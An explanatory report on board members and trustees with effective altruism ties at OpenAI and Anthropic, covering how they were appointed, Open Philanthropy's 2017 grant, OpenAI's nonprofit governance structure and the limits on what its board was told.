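# Directors and trustees with effective altruism ties at OpenAI and Anthropic

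## Which directors and trustees had ties to effective altruism, and what counts as a tie?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good. It took its name in Oxford in 2011 and 2012, when the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that runs the movement's main conferences and online forum. Supporters give to causes ranging from malaria prevention to farm animal welfare. Some supporters prioritize catastrophic risks and count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the gravest.

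Between 2017 and 2026, people with ties to effective altruism sat on the nonprofit board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and on two bodies at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Anthropic bodies are its board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which elects some of the directors. The ties drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They varied widely in kind. One trustee ran an effective altruism charity, and another had advised the movement's main AI funder and shared a house with that funder's director.

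### Open Philanthropy

The movement's main funder of work on AI risk is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

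A grant from Open Philanthropy does little to distinguish one person working on AI safety from another, because its money reaches a large share of them. Open Philanthropy compares causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money the problem already attracts, and how far more money would help. It argues that the market leaves AI safety underfunded, because a company that advances AI collects the rewards quickly while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It started funding the field in 2015, and committed $168 million to technical safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts these commitments on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

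Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement also overlap but are distinct. Open Philanthropy continues to fund the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it pays for vaccine trials and campaigns to build more housing. Its staff describe effective altruism as a community that shares many of their goals.

### Directors, trustees and public benefit corporations

A company's directors choose and oversee its leaders, especially the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Stockholders usually elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them for failing in their duties, as Anthropic described when it introduced the Trust in 2023. Directors often receive part of their pay in shares. All of this pushes them to put the stockholders' financial interests first.

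Unlike a company, a charity has no stockholders, so its directors answer to its stated purpose and no investor can vote them out. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity and later built a business underneath it, which left the charity's directors in control of a company. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company has been OpenAI Group PBC since October 2025. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board (Inside Philanthropy, 2026).

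A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is also a PBC. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public, gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic acknowledged a weakness of the PBC structure in its 2023 announcement. Directors have room to weigh the public interest, but the public gains no power to elect, remove or sue a director who ignores it.

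Anthropic created the Trust to fill that gap. A trustee holds property or a power for a purpose or for other people. Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of its stock, Class T, which carries no economic rights but lets them elect and remove certain directors. They have no financial stake in the company and do not run it. Anthropic said it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Because trustees influence the company's decisions through appointments and advice, their views affect the release of a model less directly than those of directors, who vote on the company's decisions.

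### Four kinds of tie

An effective altruism tie is a documented link to the movement of one of four kinds: a post at a movement organisation, funding from the movement's main donors, active participation in the community, or a person's own statement that they are an effective altruist. These are not equally good evidence of how someone will make decisions as a director or trustee.

A job shows what someone works on, to whom they owe a second loyalty, and that an employer with a known outlook found them suitable. Luke Muehlhauser, a former Anthropic director, is a clear case. He was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and came to lead its grantmaking on AI governance and policy. But the work itself matters more than the employer's name. When Open Philanthropy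 adopted two chief executives, Holden Karnofsky kept AI risk, biosecurity and efforts to get more people working to safeguard the long-run future, while his colleague took global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare. A job in his colleague's areas would be almost no evidence of a person's views on AI.

Funding is weaker evidence of a tie. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, and the grant brought Karnofsky onto OpenAI's board. If a grant to an employer were enough, everyone who worked at OpenAI in those years would have a tie, including Altman. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the recipient relies on the money. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) records that the grantmaker was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had significant revenue from elsewhere. By contrast, Georgetown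 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Helen Toner worked throughout her time as an OpenAI director, started with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Even so, a grant reflects the donor's opinion of the recipient, and the recipient may have a quite different opinion of the donor.

Participation in the community is the hardest tie to define because it ranges from attending a student group to sharing a home. Toner met the movement as a university student in Melbourne. The 2017 grant page discloses that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such close contact makes an exchange of ideas very likely but does not establish agreement. It is a better reason to ask whether someone should withdraw from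 a decision than to guess how they would decide.

A person's own words are the most direct evidence of belief, but "effective altruist" can mean different things. Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2013 that the organisation was proud to be part of the nascent effective altruism movement. Two years later he called GiveWell an effective altruist organisation, but warned that the term had several interpretations, some of which did not fit. In both cases he was describing an organisation he led, and he did not quite call himself an effective altruist.

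A director's silence about effective altruism can also be uninformative. When Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he published his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), which does not mention effective altruism. He gave a rough, subjective estimate of the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These views are a better guide to how he would vote on releasing a dangerous model than an advisory role nine years earlier.

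How useful a tie is as evidence therefore depends on the question. Published views are the best evidence of how someone would vote on AI safety, followed by the content of their job, and grants are much weaker evidence than either. Employment and family relationships matter most for detecting a conflict of interest, while opinions hardly matter.

It is also unclear whether a tie belongs to the person or to the seat. Participants on effective altruism forums argued about this after Altman's dismissal. Some held that OpenAI had given a seat to an effective altruist organisation, so the conduct of whoever filled it reflected on the movement. Others thought OpenAI had chosen Karnofsky mostly for other reasons. The grant page partly supports the first view, because it describes a partnership between two organisations and makes the seat one of its terms. But it explains the partnership by a shared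 concern with AI risk and does not contain the words "effective altruism".

### The nine people

Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Zachary Robinson have the clearest ties, since all three held senior posts at the movement's funder or its central charities. Robinson was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US when he became a trustee in 2023. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Meet the team*, he became the Centre's chief executive in February 2024 while also heading Effective Ventures Foundation, its fiscal sponsor (the legal body that houses it).

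Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, kept a much lower profile. She sat on the five-member board of Effective Ventures, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that was once an Effective Ventures project, lists her as a director. Her ties are board posts, which show a willingness to help govern effective altruism organisations but reveal less about her own opinions than a career in grantmaking would.

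The evidence is weaker for Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah. Anthropic's announcement of the first trustees lists their jobs at a policy research organisation and two global health charities, none of which is an effective altruism organisation. Anthropic's board said it looked for people with a deep understanding of AI's risks, but that understanding is not a tie to effective altruism. A grant from effective altruism donors to any of the three employers would create a weak funding tie, like the one OpenAI's staff had in 2017.

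| Person | Body | Years | Documented tie | Own description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | OpenAI nonprofit board | 2017–2021 | Co-founder and head of Open Philanthropy | Called GiveWell an effective altruist organisation, with reservations (2015) |
| Tasha McCauley | OpenAI nonprofit board | Until November 2023 | Board posts at Effective Ventures and GovAI | None confirmed |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI nonprofit board | 2021–2023 | Former work for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; employer founded on an Open Philanthropy grant | None confirmed |
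| Luke Muehlhauser | Anthropic board | Until 2024 | Led AI governance and policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy | None confirmed |
| Jason Matheny | The Trust | 2023 | None confirmed; chief executive of the RAND Corporation | None confirmed |
| Kanika Bahl | The Trust | 2023–January 2026 | None confirmed; chief executive of Evidence Action | None confirmed |
| Neil Buddy Shah | The Trust (chair) | Since 2023 | None confirmed; chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | None confirmed |
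| Paul Christiano | The Trust; OpenAI nonprofit board | 2023–April 2024; since September 2026 | Technical advisor to Open Philanthropy (disclosed in 2017) | No mention of the movement in his 2026 statement |
| Zachary Robinson | The Trust | 2023–January 2026 | Chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism; earlier interim head of Effective Ventures US | None confirmed |

Two other OpenAI directors are contested cases. The blog Astral Codex Ten discussed both soon after Altman's dismissal, in a passage that the wiki page *Tasha McCauley* reproduces. Adam D'Angelo, who voted with Toner and McCauley to remove Altman, had never explicitly identified with effective altruism or the movement concerned about AI risk. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary who joined the board after the dismissal, said he believed in effective altruism but did not seem to share its worry about AI.

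OpenAI's nonprofit board never had more than two members with a confirmed tie at once, because Toner took over Karnofsky's seat. In November 2023, Toner and McCauley made up a third of the six-member board. The New York Times identified the same two, writing that "at least two" directors had ties to the movement, as quoted in *The national security dimension of OpenAI's leadership*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Four directors voted to dismiss Altman, so the two could not have done it by themselves.

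Anthropic's board is harder to count. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, which also announced Muehlhauser's departure, names three other sitting directors: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Counting only Muehlhauser gives one director in four with a tie. But Dario Amodei had held the same advisory role at Open Philanthropy as Christiano, and if that role counts as a tie for Christiano, it must also count for him, which makes two in four. Daniela Amodei's relationship with Karnofsky, whom she later married, is a family connection outside the four kinds of tie, though it bears directly on conflicts of interest.

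At least two of the Trust's five founding members, Robinson and Christiano, had ties to effective altruism in 2023, and the number would be higher if grants to the other trustees' employers counted as ties. Christiano left in spring 2024. Robinson's term ended in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. At OpenAI, Toner and McCauley left the nonprofit board in November 2023. The board then had no member with an undisputed tie until Christiano joined nearly three years later.

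## How did people with effective altruism ties join OpenAI's board?

Karnofsky got his seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board through the 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy. McCauley joined in November 2018, and it is still unclear who proposed her. When Karnofsky was leaving, he invited Toner to replace him, and she joined in September 2021.

### The 2017 grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal to give $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. Before recommending the grant in March 2017, Open Philanthropy talked with OpenAI's leaders and consulted other AI laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisors.

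OpenAI was then about fifteen months old, and its founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion. Elon Musk, a co-founder who was still a director, donated $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was almost four-fifths of what Musk gave, but only 3% of the full $1 billion. The grant's share of OpenAI's actual budget would be a better measure, but Open Philanthropy did not publish it.

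Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit of funding OpenAI to come from working closely with it, and less from the research the money would pay for. It was looking for organisations in industry that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution), were advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, fitted best. Laboratories like these could give safety researchers a good place to work, make concern about AI risk more respectable, and shape policy discussions if transformative AI seemed close. Working closely with one would help Open Philanthropy pursue these aims and understand the field better.

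The grant was large partly because Open Philanthropy thought that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away, and it expected a close relationship with a leading laboratory to be useful in many possible futures, whereas a grant for one line of research might help in only a few.

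At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI broadly as a way to reduce risk. Open Philanthropy worried that this could backfire if laboratories turned out to need secrecy to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected that some might arise. It saw their different starting assumptions as a reason for the partnership, because each side could learn from the other.

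The blogger Hoffman (2017) took a less flattering view of the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting the endorsement of a respected AI safety funder instead. This assumes that $30 million did not matter to OpenAI, which is doubtful given Musk's $38 million contribution. OpenAI could have wanted both the money and the endorsement.

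### Karnofsky's time on the board

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), close analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that studied AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which it also funded.

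Open Philanthropy intended to judge the partnership by whether it had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It does not appear to have published the results.

In an interview some years later, Karnofsky said that part of the grant was getting Open Philanthropy a board seat "for a few years", so that it could help with governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had made the world worse by speeding up AI and the hype around it. He agreed that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

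Second-hand accounts are more favourable but hard to check. On an effective altruism forum, one participant who had discussed the matter with Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had kept drawing the attention of OpenAI's leaders to safety and governance and encouraged them to spend time on both. Another recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the board seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. Confidentiality is normal for directors, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that Karnofsky achieved nothing, but it also means that outsiders cannot trace any specific decision to him.

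Karnofsky left in the autumn of 2021, when his wife was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, but could not find an exact date. OpenAI issued no press release at the time and removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November. He had served for more than four years, about a year and a half longer than the grant was due to run.

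### McCauley's appointment in 2018

McCauley testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI that she had joined the board in November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Jurors watched parts of her video deposition in May 2026. Before that, the date was hard to find. Loeber found her name in OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 but nothing about when or how she had joined.

OpenAI's silence about her was not unusual. Loeber also found no announcement for two directors who joined the same year she did, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Sue Yoon, who had worked at a venture capital firm. OpenAI was still a small research charity, and its board attracted little interest.

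It is therefore unclear what OpenAI wanted from McCauley. The Mendocino Voice describes her as a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, which suggests she knew the technology and how to run a company. In November 2023, Loeber and DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) reported her posts at GovAI and Effective Ventures but gave no starting dates, so neither post can be assumed to explain a decision OpenAI made five years earlier.

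Some online commenters assumed, without offering evidence, that Karnofsky had picked McCauley as well as Toner. He was a director in November 2018 and could have suggested her, but so could any of the other directors. Sworn testimony might eventually answer the question. According to *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), the court released partial depositions of McCauley and Toner before the trial.

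McCauley testified that the role appealed to her because she was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure. She believed that the organisation put its mission first and could resist pressure from investors. Her reasons for joining explain little about why the board offered her a seat.

### Toner's appointment in 2021

Karnofsky, who had been Toner's boss at GiveWell, invited her to join the board when he was looking for someone to replace him, according to the Financial Times' *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. She asked people close to the board whether it had any real power to hold the company to account, and they convinced her that it did.

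OpenAI (2021) announced Helen Toner's appointment on 8 September, citing her expertise in AI policy and in AI strategy around the world. She was director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, praised her thinking about AI's long-term risks, and Sam Altman said that she understood the global AI landscape "with an emphasis on safety". The announcement included her earlier job at Open Philanthropy, where she had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy. It did not mention Holden Karnofsky or describe her as anyone's replacement.

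Her experience matched the description. She had spent nine months in Beijing in 2018 studying Chinese and working as a research affiliate on AI and defence. She had also co-written a paper that called for new ways to test AI models and for organisations to share information about AI accidents. Few people in 2021 combined knowledge of China's AI industry, American security policy and AI safety.

She had also headed Effective Altruism Melbourne, according to DailyAI. In 2024 she told the Financial Times that she had been much less involved in the movement in recent years, mostly because of groupthink and hero worship in the community. She did not say whether she had already become less involved when she joined OpenAI's board.

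Toner thought that temperament had counted for a lot, because the board wanted someone "agreeable and practical and a bridge builder" who would not cause too much trouble. She said this after the fight over Altman, and no other director has publicly confirmed it. If she was right, the board cared at least as much about a new director's temperament as about their beliefs.

### Was there an "Open Philanthropy seat"?

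After Altman's dismissal, several commentators described Toner's board seat as belonging to Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten, as copied in *Tasha McCauley*, Open Philanthropy gained the seat by supporting OpenAI, and it later went to Toner. Loeber called the seat "bought-and-paid-for". He inferred that Karnofsky had chosen Toner, based on their shared history at Open Philanthropy and his own impression that Karnofsky's seat was permanent.

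Toner's later interview confirmed Loeber's claim that Karnofsky chose her as a candidate. But Karnofsky only recommended her, so the other directors could have appointed someone else. A right to nominate would have let Open Philanthropy put forward a successor whom the board had to accept or at least consider.

Open Philanthropy named Karnofsky as the person who would join the board, but the published grant terms contain no right to replace him or to keep the seat after he left. OpenAI's founders were familiar with explicit appointment rights. Later in 2017, they discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk could have filled four of 12 board seats and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever one each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

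It is less clear how long the arrangement with Karnofsky was meant to last. The funding was for three years, but Open Philanthropy gave no end date for the seat. A reader who replied to Loeber nevertheless wrote that the deal covered only three years and had long since expired. Karnofsky's phrase "for a few years" suggests he saw it as temporary. He stayed after the three years, which could mean either that the seat had no time limit or that the other directors were happy to keep him.

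Events in 2021 and 2023 also suggest that Open Philanthropy recommended Toner rather than appointed her. Toner described the board as filtering candidates, which it would have had little reason to do if Open Philanthropy could name a director itself. When she left in November 2023, no one from Open Philanthropy replaced her. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Open Philanthropy might have chosen not to press a claim to the seat during a crisis, but there is no sign that it ever made one.

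On this evidence, Toner got her seat because a departing director recommended her and the board agreed. The main uncertainty is that Open Philanthropy published a summary of its reasoning but not the grant agreement, which could contain further terms. Toner also does not appear to have taken over Karnofsky's joint oversight of safety and governance work, since OpenAI's announcement of her appointment did not assign her that duty.

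### Money, expertise, networks and equity

Money explains Karnofsky's appointment better than it explains the other two, since his seat and the $30 million were parts of the same proposal. But OpenAI may not have needed the money badly enough to sell a seat for it. The forum participant who had spoken with Karnofsky recalled Altman's attitude as relaxed and welcoming, and added that young organisations routinely give board seats to major funders. By this account, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round sooner if Open Philanthropy had declined. A critic in the same discussion asked why OpenAI would give up something as valuable as a board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise funds. The participant was sympathetic to the grant, and no public document from OpenAI settles the question.

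Open Philanthropy's grant explains much less about Toner's appointment in 2021. By then the three years of funding had ended, with no public sign of a second grant, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, so OpenAI had no obvious financial reason to please Open Philanthropy. McCauley joined while the grant was still running, but nothing links her appointment to it.

OpenAI said it chose Toner for her expertise in AI risk, and its other appointments that year make this explanation more credible. When Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman and CIA officer, joined in May 2021, OpenAI (2021) wrote that its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. Hurd had no known tie to effective altruism. Four months later the board added Toner, a second policy specialist, who knew about AI safety. The board seems to have been filling gaps in its knowledge, though announcements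 of new directors are complimentary and seldom mention who else was considered.

Karnofsky could offer a grantmaker's view of the whole field and contacts at the small number of organisations working on AI risk. OpenAI hardly needed him to explain the technical side, since it already employed Dario Amodei and Christiano.

Expertise in AI risk is difficult to separate from membership of the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field that a board looking for a specialist in AI risk would probably have found someone with an effective altruism tie, even if it had no interest in the movement.

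Personal networks played a documented part in two of the three appointments. Karnofsky approached Toner because he knew her work. In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's would help the two organisations communicate. It also relied largely on the views of its technical advisors, two of whom were OpenAI employees, when it ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates for a partnership. The appointees therefore came from a small pool, and there is no evidence that OpenAI advertised the seats or ran a formal search, though this does not show that they were poor choices.

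McCauley's known connections come too late to explain how she joined OpenAI's board. Loeber pointed out that she and Toner both sat on GovAI's six-member advisory board in 2023, alongside an Open Philanthropy employee. He argued that such closely associated directors were likely to vote together, but their association cannot explain McCauley's appointment because Toner joined OpenAI's board almost three years after her.

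The explanation with the least support is that the board picked Karnofsky, McCauley and Toner because it wanted directors without equity. OpenAI did value such directors later, and when it announced Altman's dismissal in 2023 it stressed that most of its board held no shares in the company. But Karnofsky and McCauley joined when OpenAI had no equity for anyone to hold, because it did not create its for-profit arm until 2019. Equity could have mattered in Toner's case, though OpenAI did not mention it when it appointed her. The board was also willing to include people with large investments in technology. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, served for almost five years before he left in 2023, citing potential conflicts with his investments. And almost no one holds equity in OpenAI, so a lack of it could hardly explain why the board picked these three.

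### A larger share of a smaller board

The board's size changed more than the number of directors with effective altruism ties did. The table combines the tax filings Loeber collected with the board membership the Financial Times reports for when Toner joined and for November 2023.

| Date | Directors | Directors with a clear tie |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | 6 | Karnofsky |
| End of 2018 | 7 | Karnofsky, McCauley |
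| End of 2020 | 8 | Karnofsky, McCauley |
| Toner's arrival, 2021 | 9 | McCauley, Toner |
| Before Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | 6 | McCauley, Toner |

The counts for 2018 and 2021 are approximate. The 2018 filing omits Reid Hoffman, although his LinkedIn profile dates his arrival to March of that year. The 2021 filing lists both Karnofsky and Toner because each served for part of the year, and they may have overlapped for a few weeks. The Financial Times' figure of nine excludes Karnofsky.

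Hoffman, Hurd and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left between January and July 2023. The remaining directors did not replace them. Press reports cited by a reader of Loeber's essay attributed this to a stalemate over candidates. The share of directors with a clear tie therefore rose from two in nine to two in six, although nobody with such a tie had joined since 2021.

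## What powers did OpenAI's nonprofit directors hold before November 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had formal control of the whole organisation. They chose one another, could dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason, and owed investors no duty to make money. But they depended on the executives they oversaw for most of their information. Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes in November 2023, so they generally needed two colleagues to join them to use the board's main powers.

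### The chain of control

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit and the nonprofit would receive everything above it. The first investors' limit was 100 times what they put in. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from November 2023, OpenAI later decided to raise the limit by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

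The new company was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits but do not manage it. The charity was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

OpenAI later added another company between the charity and the business. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* sets out the chain as it stood in September 2025, a month before OpenAI restructured:

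1. The directors governed OpenAI, Inc., the charity.
2. The charity owned and controlled all of OpenAI GP LLC, a company that managed the business on its behalf.
3. OpenAI GP LLC controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company.

Much of this was probably in place by the spring of 2023, because an investment agreement from that April already refers to OpenAI Global.

A holding company owned the majority of OpenAI Global, pooling the stakes of the charity, the employees and most investors, and Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The right to manage OpenAI Global belonged to OpenAI GP LLC, and therefore to the charity's directors, although a majority owner can normally choose who runs a company. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, as OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023) pointed out.

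Investors accepted these terms in writing. The April 2023 agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an entity that held investments in OpenAI, opens with a warning that OpenAI might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. OpenAI could put all its cash into research and pay investors nothing.

Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

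### What the directors could decide

The bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016 give the most detail about the directors' powers. OpenAI filed them with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The bylaws limited the board to seven directors, but nine served in 2021, so OpenAI must have amended them at least once. Other provisions may also have changed by 2023.

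Some charities have members who elect the directors, much as stockholders do in a company. OpenAI's bylaws made the directors the charity's only members, so they alone could elect a director, remove one with or without cause, set the size of the board and amend the bylaws. The certificate of incorporation, filed a month earlier, gave the charity no members, but under either document nobody outside the board had a vote. Directors were supposed to face election every year, but each stayed in office until the board elected a successor.

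The directors could also remove the chief executive with or without cause, although a dismissed executive kept any rights under an employment contract. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in Musk's lawsuit that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities. He considered dismissal appropriate if the board decides the chief executive is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but his opinion on this point matches OpenAI's bylaws.

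The directors also had the more unusual power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. The decision mattered financially because Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, and its other commercial terms would end once OpenAI reached AGI. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* that such a task would be unusual for most boards, but that OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a mission defined by AGI. The directors never used this power before November 2023, and they would have needed detailed knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased models to use it well.

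The board also voted on major contracts. Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that she voted for that year's agreement with Microsoft, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained further rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Schizer argued that the charity gave up significant value in the deal without properly evaluating what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the charity's stake was now worth about $200 billion.

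Investors could not vote the directors out, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware could hold them to the charity's purpose. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, reminded both attorneys general in a letter that they had authority over the board's decisions.

### The duty to the mission

OpenAI's directors had to advance the charity's mission, which OpenAI described in 2019 as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The capped-profit company's main legal duty was likewise to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, even if investors and employees lost some or all of their stake as a result. As an extreme example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, and to pay investors little or nothing, if that would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise.

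Three specialists in nonprofit law, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), concluded that OpenAI had designed the structure to keep its charitable purpose first, but stressed that the board still had to exercise oversight. The directors' duty to that purpose gave them a reason to refuse a profitable product but no criteria for deciding which ones to refuse.

All six directors, including Altman, had this duty, so concern about catastrophic risk was part of the job whether or not a director had a tie to effective altruism. In a 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned about machines pursuing badly specified goals and people misusing AI, and argued that its mission required billions of dollars. Directors could sincerely disagree about whether a quick release that paid for research would serve humanity better than waiting.

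### What the directors were able to find out

McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. The three outside directors in November 2023 had other work. Toner was at Georgetown, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. By 2019 most of OpenAI's staff worked for the capped-profit company, and there is no sign that the directors had staff of their own. The people who could explain a model's safety tests to the board ultimately reported to Altman.

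The 2016 bylaws gave directors some ways around this. Each could inspect the charity's books and records, and the board could set up advisory committees that included outsiders. But most of the work took place in the company below the charity, and a director has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it. The bylaws also protected directors who relied in good faith on what executives told them, which made trusting the executives less risky.

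The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best-known example. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that nobody had told the board in advance and that directors learned of it on Twitter, as Silicon UK reported. She repeated this under oath in 2026, saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Neither was a neutral witness, since Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis worked for Musk, the plaintiff, and had four children with him. But their interests differed, and both said the board was not informed of the release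 beforehand.

Altman's defenders question how much the episode matters. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* accepts her account but finds no public evidence that Altman broke a rule or clear board expectation. It quotes Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, who pointed out that the underlying model had been available since March 2022 and that ChatGPT was a safer version of it. Few people expected it to become so popular. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of misconduct, but the episode still shows a limit on the board's power, because directors could not object to a release they had not heard about.

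OpenAI launched the OpenAI Startup Fund in late 2021 to invest in other AI companies, and by May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments from investors, including Microsoft. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported that Altman was the fund's legal owner. Because neither the charity nor the company owned it, the fund was outside the chain through which the directors controlled everything else. Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if his dismissal had lasted, and OpenAI did not answer.

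Toner said that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, while constantly presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly and was always meant to be temporary. Quartz reported that OpenAI removed him as owner in March 2024 and said he had never had a personal investment or financial interest in the fund. At the 2026 trial, Altman added that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that anyone else in the role would have faced adverse tax consequences (Lopatto and Field, 2026). These replies make it less likely that Altman profited from the fund, but they do not address Toner's complaint that he had not told the board.

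Her most serious allegation was that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that three enhancements to GPT-4 had received safety approval, and Toner later discovered that only one had. If the account is accurate, this had worse consequences than the silence about ChatGPT, because directors who believed the approvals existed had no reason to ask questions. Altman testified that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board and described himself as honest and trustworthy.

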